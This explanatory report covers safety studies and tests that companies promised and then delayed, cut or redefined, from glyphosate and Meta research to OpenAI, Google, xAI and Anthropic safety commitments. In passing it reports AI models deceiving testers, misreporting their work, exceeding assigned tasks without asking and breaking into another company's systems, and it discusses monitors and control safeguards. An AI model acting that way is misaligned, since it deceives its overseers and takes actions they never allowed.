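On 27 September 2023 four environmental groups filed a criminal complaint with prosecutors in Vienna against the Bayer-led group of glyphosate companies, according to Agence Europe. PAN Europe's *Criminal Complaint Against Bayer for Concealing Glyphosate Risks to Pregnant Women* relies partly on the trimesium study. *NGOs accuse Bayer of hiding glyphosate risk data* (2023) reports that the same prosecutors had opened an inquiry in 2019 after an earlier complaint. When the Commission later renewed glyphosate's approval, six groups asked it to review the decision. GMWatch reports that campaigners then took their objections,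 including concerns about the developing brain, to court. These complaints are accusations and add no evidence about why the study was missing.

The EU had also not made such studies compulsory by November 2024, when PAN Europe (2024) complained to member states about this. EFSA minutes (2026) that summarise the Commission's work list the data requirements for pesticides among the rules under revision. Requiring the test for every pesticide would end the argument over whether a company needed to mention one it had already done.

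### Research stopped at Meta

The companies in the pesticide cases finished their studies, but a company can also stop research when an early result looks bad. US school districts that are suing Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over harm to young people accuse it of doing this. Their court filings, unsealed in November 2025, describe a 2020 project in which Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied what happened when people deactivated their accounts. According to internal documents quoted in the filings, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others. The school districts say Meta then ended the project instead of publishing the finding or following it up.

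Meta says it stopped because the method was flawed. Studies of this kind do have a serious weakness, because participants know they have left Facebook, and those who believe it is bad for them may report feeling better for that reason alone. But Meta could have foreseen this problem before the study began, so it is a weaker reason for stopping after the result was known. The filings also present only one side's case, and the plaintiffs chose which documents to quote.

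The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues had already paid people to stay off Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those people reported slightly higher well-being than a control group. This makes Meta's similar finding more believable, though participants in that experiment also knew they had left Facebook.

Claims about Meta's virtual reality products are harder to check. In September 2025 former Meta researchers told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had suppressed research on harm to children who used the products. Meta denied this and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including the safety and well-being of young people, since the start of 2022. Managers could have approved that many and still turned down the studies most likely to find harm, which would then have no results for anyone to examine.

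### What a fair test would need

A study that nobody ran has no result, so it can't be classed as favourable or unfavourable. Its likely result can be judged only indirectly, and each way of judging it can mislead.

Pilot data are closest to the planned study but usually come from few participants, so chance has a large effect on them. A study that a company completes late gives an actual result, as the Makena trial did when it found no benefit. But studies that finish may differ from those that never do, especially if companies abandon the ones that are going badly. Other researchers may run a similar study, though often with different people, doses or measurements.

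Finished but undisclosed studies are easier to test for bias, because the results exist. A fair comparison would need a list of studies compiled without regard to their results or to whether the company had disclosed them. Reviewers would then judge every study by the same standard, without knowing which ones had been missing. They would also have to compare studies that are similar in other ways, such as age. Older studies may go missing more often because products change hands, and they may also use less sensitive methods.

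The sample would have to be larger than 35 studies to show reliably whether missing studies are unfavourable more often than disclosed ones. If 80% of missing studies and 50% of disclosed ones were unfavourable, and about a quarter of all studies were missing, researchers with a sample of 35 would have at best about a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With 100 studies, the chance would be about three in four.

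Researchers could start from the database that Mangas and colleagues built for EFSA, which records the results of 104 developmental studies, covering 97 chemicals, in a standard form based on the EPA's reviews. They could look for each study in the European dossiers and compare the results of the missing studies with the rest. But some of the chemicals will have no European dossier, so the usable sample may be much smaller, and researchers might have to add other types of toxicity study.

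The database would also miss anything companies withheld from the EPA. Testing laboratories keep lists of their studies that government inspectors can see, and Mie and Rudén propose comparing those lists with the dossiers. The lists should include studies a company stopped partway through, because laboratory rules require a final report for those too.

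## Research and testing that AI developers promised

People outside an AI company cannot inspect lists like those that toxicology laboratories keep. The public learns about safety work that AI developers promised and then cut back mostly from former staff and journalists, and occasionally from the companies themselves.

### OpenAI's 20% promise

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, which would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said the company was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute is computing power, which for AI mostly means time on specialised chips called GPUs.

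The research plan depended on a lot of computing power. OpenAI wanted to build an AI system roughly as good as a human at alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and then run it on a vast scale to do the remaining work. Before relying on the system, researchers would have to check it for hidden problems. They would also deliberately train badly behaved models to test whether their methods could detect the bad behavior. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

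In the announcement, OpenAI set no yearly amounts and didn't say how it would measure the 20% or who would check it. It also didn't reserve all the compute for the new team, since it expected "many teams" to contribute. But it described the team's work as additional to its existing work to make current models such as ChatGPT safer.

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing six people familiar with the team, that it never received anything close to the promised share. It got a much smaller amount in the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Executives routinely refused its requests for extra GPU time between budgets. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one,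 but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and people close to a team that lost a budget fight may not be neutral. But Leike made a similar complaint under his own name, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost his influence after Altman returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If so, Sutskever's loss of influence can't be the whole explanation.

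A later New Yorker investigation of Altman reported that the team received 1 to 2% of the company's compute, less than it was promised. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spoke to more than 100 people for the investigation, according to Mother Jones (2026).

OpenAI says it kept the promise. Five senators asked the company in a letter (US Senate, 2024) whether it would honour the promise and, if not, what percentage it was devoting to safety research. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years. It said the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Promises to Provide US Government Early Access to Future Foundational AI* (2024) reports that Altman also described the commitment as "at least 20%" for company-wide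 safety.

The original announcement did involve more than one team, as OpenAI says, but the compute was for controlling superintelligent AI, and the announcement treated the safety of current models as separate work. If OpenAI now counts all its safety work towards the 20%, it is including work it was already doing when it made the promise. In its answer to the senators, OpenAI restated the commitment without saying how much compute it had used.

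Another 20% figure, from August 2026, is easy to confuse with this one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports on the extra compute used by a new system that monitors OpenAI's models for misbehaviour. The figure is relative to the compute needed to run the monitored models, and is not a share of the company's chips, budget or researchers (Xataka, *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*). So it doesn't show that OpenAI delivered the 2023 promise late.

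### How much 20% could mean

One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% each year for four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year at first with most of the compute in the fourth year. The South China Morning Post added to the confusion by describing it as 20% of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could take to include chips the company had yet to buy.

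Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 units of computing a year, and the company's total then doubled every year, to 200, 400 and 800 units. The doubling is an assumption, but AI companies were expanding quickly.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of everything, including new chips | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 |
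| 20% of the July 2023 amount every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% of the July 2023 amount every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1% of the July 2023 amount for three years, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

The most generous reading gives 15 times as much compute as the two least generous. Under those two, OpenAI could say it had kept its promise after spending only 20 of its 1,500 units, or 1.3%, on the problem over four years. The wording "secured to date" rules out the first row, although that is probably what many people understood by a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

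If the last row is what OpenAI meant, even the New Yorker's 1 to 2% would have been on schedule in the first year. Leaving most of the compute until the end could make sense, because the plan was to build an automated researcher first and then scale it up. But it is hard to believe that OpenAI was saving the compute for a team it broke up in the tenth month. It could still spend the compute elsewhere in the company, since the four years don't end until July 2027. Like the Tavneos trial, the promise had a distant end date and no earlier milestones that anyone could check.

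OpenAI may have had a sound scientific reason to move the compute. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that Kahn summarised as more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on future ones. That may be the better way to make AI safe, but they described it only after the team had gone, and OpenAI later told the senators that the promise still stood.

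The other two explanations fit at least as well. OpenAI could use the GPUs it didn't give the safety team to train or run products, so refusing the team's requests had an obvious commercial benefit, though Kahn doesn't report the executives' reasons. The team also couldn't point to a specific quarter in which OpenAI had broken the promise, because there was no agreed way to calculate the 20%.

### The one-week test of GPT-4o

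In 2023, OpenAI and other companies promised the White House that they would test their models for dangers before release. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Three people told the Washington Post that safety staff felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Before testing began, the company had already invited employees to a launch party. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three people said.

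OpenAI disputed some of this. A member of its preparedness team confirmed that the evaluations took place in a single week and that the timing was "squeezed", but said a week was enough to complete them. The team had rehearsed and had human evaluators ready in several cities. It had also agreed with senior executives that if the tests found something alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

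Everyone agrees that the testing lasted one week, but they disagree about whether that was long enough. The White House commitments set no minimum length for testing, so a one-week test did not break them. Staff had expected the model to pass, and the Post described no danger that the testers missed.

The better criticism is that OpenAI chose the date first and fitted the testing to it. The fallback plan partly answers this, because it let executives respond to a bad result without cancelling the launch. But the plan could only work if testing revealed a problem within the week and someone had time to consider it. The preparedness team had warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that its time would be limited.

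Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models can copy themselves. Meta replied that it does test whether its models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could be an early step towards self-replication. This looks like a clearer lapse than OpenAI's week, because the White House commitments specifically mentioned testing for self-replication. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly.

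Senator Chuck Grassley cited the rushed tests in a letter to OpenAI, and Held said the company had committed to allowing more time in future. OpenAI may not have kept that commitment. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that people testing its newer models sometimes had only days, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient. This could well be true, since a computer can run in an afternoon what once took people weeks, and the number of days is a poor measure of thoroughness. Even so, a shorter testing period would not meet a commitment to allow more time.

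### Government access before release

In November 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, announced at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that governments and leading AI companies had agreed to work together on testing new models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the major developers had still not given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access to their models.

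Whether the companies had broken a promise depends on what they had agreed to. The UK recorded the outcome in a statement by the session's chair, not in a contract, and the statement did not specify which models the institute would see or how long before release. Sunak could therefore present it as a deal on pre-release testing, while a company could honestly think it had agreed only to cooperate in some form. Pre-release testing also posed practical problems, because developers often keep changing a model until shortly before launch and don't want to share trade secrets. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that it was a nice idea but very hard to carry out.

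The senators who asked about the 20% also asked OpenAI to commit to letting US agencies test its next major model before release. Altman wrote on X that the company was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute early access, according to Bloomberg. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the institute in August 2024.

Such access has since become more routine, at least for some developers. The UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the institute found that the model was more likely than two earlier ones to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. So this is mostly a case of slow delivery, if the Bletchley statement was a promise at all. The British government learns from the tests but can't use them to block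 a release.

### Untested versions and missed approvals

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on selected material. Someone who wanted help with a biological weapon might fine-tune a model to bring out skills it doesn't show in ordinary use, so testing only the ordinary version could make the model look safer than it is. OpenAI had committed to testing fine-tuned versions, but in April 2025 Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argued that it was doing so only in a limited way. The company's published reports gave results for a fine-tuned GPT-4o but not for newer, more capable models such as o1 and o3-mini.

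OpenAI told the Financial Times that there was no agreed recipe for this kind of testing and that it had been open about its methods in its reports. Adler relied on those reports, so he couldn't tell whether OpenAI had run other tests and kept them private. Later that month, OpenAI rewrote its framework. By Adler's reading, it now had to test fine-tuned versions only of models that anyone can download and modify, so skipping those tests for its other models would no longer break a promise. OpenAI did test fine-tuned versions of a downloadable model before releasing it in August 2025.

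OpenAI and Microsoft, its biggest investor at the time, had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases in advance. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. When Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told the New York Times about this in 2024, Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used the model. It later confirmed that the tests had used it on a small scale and that the board had not reviewed them.

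The evidence for a second gap is weaker. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told OpenAI's directors that winter that the joint board had approved three new features for GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one. Toner later voted to fire Altman, so she isn't a neutral witness, and he could have been mistaken about the approvals. A public list of the joint board's approvals would have settled the matter. In September 2024 OpenAI gave a committee of its own directors the power to delay releases over safety concerns.

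In October 2024, Anthropic reported its own lapses from the first year of its safety framework. It said it had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and that some of its tests might have understated the models' abilities because staff had left out standard techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be minimal and said it had used the three extra days to improve the tests. Its new policy allowed six months between rounds of testing instead of three, partly to avoid rushed work.

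The three-day delay in testing hardly matters, because a late test still gives a result. The weak tests could have mattered much more, because a test that fails to bring out a dangerous ability is falsely reassuring. Anthropic said its models were far enough below the danger thresholds that this did not change the result. Outsiders had to take its word for that, but they knew about both problems only because the company disclosed them.

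### When the product waited

Developers sometimes delay a product for safety work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed the first version of its Claude model by roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the model was. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report, says rivals were preparing new models and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released the model slightly late.

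That is about as long as OpenAI spent testing GPT-4o. The difference is that Anthropic moved the launch to fit the tests.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes didn't accurately report what it had done, and went beyond its assigned tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

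An improvement may have caused part of the problem. Mint reports that the model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to slack off when a task got difficult. Persistence makes an AI system more useful, but the system may also keep going when it should stop and ask for permission.

OpenAI finished the tests, disliked the results, said so publicly and gave up a planned release, which is strong evidence that developers don't always launch first and deal with safety later. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. It also notes that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but that the Wall Street Journal's original report didn't name them. Without the names and scores, outsiders can't tell how strict OpenAI's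 standard is or whether an earlier model would have met it.

The decision probably hurt OpenAI less than it would have in another year. The company still had GPT-6 Astra, had added two more GPT-6 models the week before, and said others would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. It was also under heavy pressure. Its models had broken into another company's systems in July, and 15 Republican state attorneys general had told OpenAI that it might have broken the law, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August. That month OpenAI had already delayed the original GPT-6 Astra to strengthen its security, but it started releasing the model less than four weeks later.

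Releasing another misbehaving model in that atmosphere could have been very expensive. The shelving therefore fits the view that companies follow their commercial interests, but it shows that those interests don't always favour skipping safety work. A drug's rare side effects may take years to appear and can be hard to tell apart from the illness. When an AI agent breaks into a company, the victim may notice within days and know whom to blame, so the agent's developer has more reason than a drugmaker to find the problem first.

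Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was delaying the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of building a model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and had set up restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models from theft. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

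He called six weeks "substantial", because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, even after losing six weeks, Anthropic would make more progress in a year than it had at its old pace.

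Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic had listed on the stock market on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, so the rise doesn't prove that the delay pleased investors. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that slowing down for safety always makes a developer's share price fall immediately.

Neither delay fulfilled an earlier promise to do a particular study by a particular date. Each company chose when to pause and can choose when to resume. Adler criticized earlier pauses at both companies for the same reason, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". The blogger thezvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the major developers already test their models before release, but that this doesn't mean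 the tests constrain the developers.

Amodei largely agrees that voluntary steps aren't enough, because a single developer that ignores them could put everyone at risk. He wants a law that requires independent testing and lets regulators block the training or release of a model they consider too dangerous. Meanwhile, he has said that Anthropic will extend its own delay if Anthropic itself isn't satisfied with its safety work by January.

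## Safety reports and policies that AI developers postponed or rewrote

In July 2023, Google and other AI companies promised the White House that they would run safety tests and publish the results in a report with every major public release of a model more powerful than the existing ones. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) quotes the required contents, which were the safety evaluations (including those for dangerous capabilities), the model's significant limitations, its effects on problems such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. Google made similar promises in a G7 code of conduct in October 2023 and at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where it also agreed to explain what part governments and other outsiders play in its risk assessments.

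The wording that Nolan and Kahn quote sets no deadline for a report. Developers have since published reports late, argued that a promise didn't cover a particular model, and rewritten promises they no longer wanted to keep.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet, but published no model card. On 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google still hadn't published the report. It also didn't answer when asked whether it had given the model to the UK's AI Security Institute or its American counterpart, although it had let the UK institute evaluate earlier Gemini models.

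Google published the six-page card in mid-April, three weeks after the release. One AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google published a longer report in late June.

That August, 60 UK lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The lawmakers complained that the card lacked "any substantive detail about external evaluations" and that Google still wouldn't confirm whether government institutes had tested the model. Google replied that it was keeping its Seoul commitments, and that the British institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5.

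If so, Google did the tests and published the results late. But it took almost five months to answer a simple question about who had done the tests.

How late the detailed report was depends on what counts as a release. Google called the March version a preview, and said in May that a full technical report would come with the final version. If only the final version counts as a release, the full report wasn't due in March. But the public could already use the preview, so any risks it posed were already present. The lawmakers therefore asked Google to define deployment as when the public gets access, and to publish its reports on a fixed timetable.

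Other companies also fell short that year. OpenAI published the card for Deep Research, its research tool, weeks after launching it, and Meta's card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's. OpenAI also said it would publish no safety report for GPT-4.1, because the model was "not a frontier model" and its own o3 and o4-mini outperformed it on many tests. That position is defensible, since the White House promise covered only models that advanced the state of the art. It also means the public can't tell from the missing report how much OpenAI tested GPT-4.1.

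### xAI's framework and its 50% limit

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was late with its safety framework itself. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, reports that the company published a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders. A fuller version followed in August, six months after the deadline xAI had accepted under the Seoul commitments. xAI could say that it published something in February, but a framework with blanks where the rules should be gives outsiders nothing to hold it to.

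The August version did contain one clear rule. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. MASK establishes what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else and counts how often it lies. A week after publishing the rule, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. The company said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding.

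This argument has some merit, because a model that mostly writes code may rarely face situations like those in MASK. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts on a user's behalf. A coding agent changes files and then reports what it did, so the user needs that report to be true. If xAI thought coding models should be exempt, it could have said so in the framework, which it had finished only a week earlier. By then it must have known that a coding model was about to come out.

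A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. On a test with 1,000 questions, for example, chance alone would typically move a score near 50% by about 1.6 percentage points either way. The model's true rate may have been on either side of the limit.

xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 was tested and its score is public, but the result had no consequence. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published its *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside reviewers graded nine AI companies. The index gave xAI an F and described its thresholds as "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connected a breach to the decision to deploy.

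### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026, was about a safeguard that OpenAI had not put in place. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), this was the first model OpenAI treated as High risk in cybersecurity. It had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model was capable enough to be High risk, but treated it that way as a precaution because it could not rule out the possibility.

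A High rating in cybersecurity triggers safeguards against both misuse by customers and misalignment, which here means the model itself doing things its developer doesn't want, such as copying itself out of OpenAI's systems or sabotaging research. OpenAI put the safeguards against misuse in place. For misalignment, it had begun monitoring its staff's use of such models five months earlier, but the monitoring only caught problems after they happened. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against misalignment.

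The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, and therefore California's SB 53, which had taken effect the month before. OpenAI had already given its defence in the system card, where it said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

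The dispute turns on three passages in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Passage | Wording |
|---|---|
| The risk from a High rating in cybersecurity | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", a model that could bypass OpenAI's controls could compromise its ability to manage all other risks |
| The safeguards required | Safeguards against misalignment that meet the High standard "for large-scale internal deployment" |
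| The response to long-range autonomy | If a model is rated High or Critical in any tracked category, "require a 'misalignment' safeguards report" |

The second passage supports the critics. It sets a condition about the scale of internal use but none about autonomy, which OpenAI could have added if it had wanted to. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, wrote on X that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler came to the same conclusion.

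The first passage partly supports OpenAI's reading, because it describes the danger only for models with long-range autonomy. The third passage is confusing. Taken literally, it requires a report on misalignment for any model rated High in any category, including biology, where OpenAI was already giving its recent models that rating. OpenAI probably meant it to cover only models with long-range autonomy. The framework is therefore less clear than the critics say, but the sentence that states the requirement supports their reading.

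Even on OpenAI's reading, somebody had to establish that the model lacked this autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a public test of tasks on a computer's command line. Its Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an older and weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously. According to OpenAI's own card, testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw that the model was still finding new results on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. Those testers had set the tasks, so this doesn't prove long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it, but it makes confidently ruling out that autonomy harder to justify.

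OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but treated it as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy, even though it had no good way of finding any. Applying the same caution to autonomy would have meant requiring the safeguards.

The autonomy test is missing because OpenAI didn't run it, rather than because it withheld the results. The gap goes back to an earlier rewrite of the company's safety policy. OpenAI used to track "Model Autonomy" as one of its main risk categories. In April 2025 it split the category up and moved long-range autonomy to a list of research topics, for which it promised further study rather than thresholds. Ten months later its defence depended on that capability, which it no longer tracked as a main risk and still couldn't measure well.

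The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. No ruling seems to have become public by December 2026.

### The same framework after July 2026

In July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, critics accused OpenAI of ignoring a stricter rule. At the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that an internally deployed model looked "awfully like" it had met the criteria. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, agreed, pointing out that the model had "operated independently".

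According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused some uses of its most advanced models in its research systems. It later paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. On 7 August it determined that a different model, Astra, might be Critical. A significant number of Astra workloads stayed on hold until they met new security rules, but others continued.

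OpenAI decides whether the new rules met "a Critical standard", and that determines whether this amounted to a halt. But it did describe the rules publicly. They include monitoring designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, or they are expected to pause the work.

OpenAI also admitted that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models could use tools. That is some evidence for the critics' concern in February that its internal safeguards were too weak, but it doesn't show that the safeguards they wanted for GPT-5.3-Codex would have prevented the July break-in, which involved other models.

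In the February card, OpenAI promised to clarify the framework's wording. In August it said that it would "evolve" the framework, and on 28 September it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI had changed its practices more than its written rules. By 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it monitored all internal deployments that use tools and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use. These measures cover much of what the critics had asked for. But SB 53 binds a developer to its published framework, so the law may not cover practices that OpenAI describes only in a blog post.

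### Gemini 3 Deep Think

On 12 February 2026, a week after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. The update raised a similar question about when a promise to test applies. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The new version of Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

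The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any safety evaluations for its Deep Think update. A spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed it could safely release the update. The following week Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, so that for seven days people were using an unannounced model while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

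Google's first answer is weak even if it was accurate, because Google's promise depends on performance, and someone trying to misuse a system cares about what it can do, not why it improved. The jump from 31.1% to 84.6% doesn't prove that Google had switched models, since a mode that spends longer on each problem can score higher without any change to the underlying model. The second answer is better because, if it is true, Google did the tests and just hadn't published them.

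The Midas Project's inference is plausible but unconfirmed. If it is right, the inaccurate answer is more serious than the week's delay in publishing the card. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about compliance, though a court would have to decide whether a reply to a campaign group's question counts as one.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic changed its promise openly. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the company's September 2023 promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" it had safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. This meant Anthropic would pause if a model reached a certain level of capability before a matching safeguard was in place. Gallagher calls this the strongest safety commitment that any leading developer had made.

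Anthropic made small changes before the large one. Version 2.2, of May 2025, narrowed a security standard that Anthropic applies to its more dangerous models. The standard had never required protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. A revised footnote extended that exception to sophisticated insiders in general, according to Anthropic's notes on each version.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to reinforce what had worked, improve the policy where necessary, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The new policy contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports with rules for outside review, and an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors.

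Holden Karnofsky's main reason for the change was that the old promise pressured Anthropic to find that its models lacked dangerous capabilities. Tests of such capabilities often give unclear results, and the staff interpreting them knew that finding a dangerous capability could force an expensive slowdown. He was describing a risk in the policy's design rather than a known failure.

His argument is good, but it would also support a policy other than version 3.0. Anthropic could have kept the promise and let outsiders judge whether a model had crossed the threshold. Instead it dropped the promise and added outside review. Its staff now have less reason to play down a dangerous result, but such a result also requires less of the company. The public benefits from this change only if somebody acts on what Anthropic reports.

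Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave competition as the reason, telling Time magazine that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". If five developers are equally careful and equally close to building a dangerous model, one that stops removes at most a fifth of the danger. It removes less if its customers and researchers move to the other four, or if it was more careful than they were. But a promise can also influence other companies. After Anthropic published its policy in 2023, others published frameworks with a similar structure, and they might copy a retreat as well.

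Kaplan's reason also does badly on one test of a sound excuse, whether the facts changed after the promise. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and by 2026 the situation had changed mainly in that keeping the promise had become more expensive. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted, in a passage Gallagher quotes, that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that the investors and providers of computing power who fund billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate commitments that cut their returns. Anthropic does better on the other two tests, since it gave its reasons when it made the change and offered the risk reports as a partial substitute.

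### The critics' case

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers asked Anthropic to reverse the change. They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the four companies had made pausing depend on what their competitors do. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". They still gave Anthropic the highest grade of the nine companies they graded, a C+.

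According to the institute, Anthropic and OpenAI now endorse having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But all of them want other companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify, which makes such a pledge very hard to break. They haven't defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

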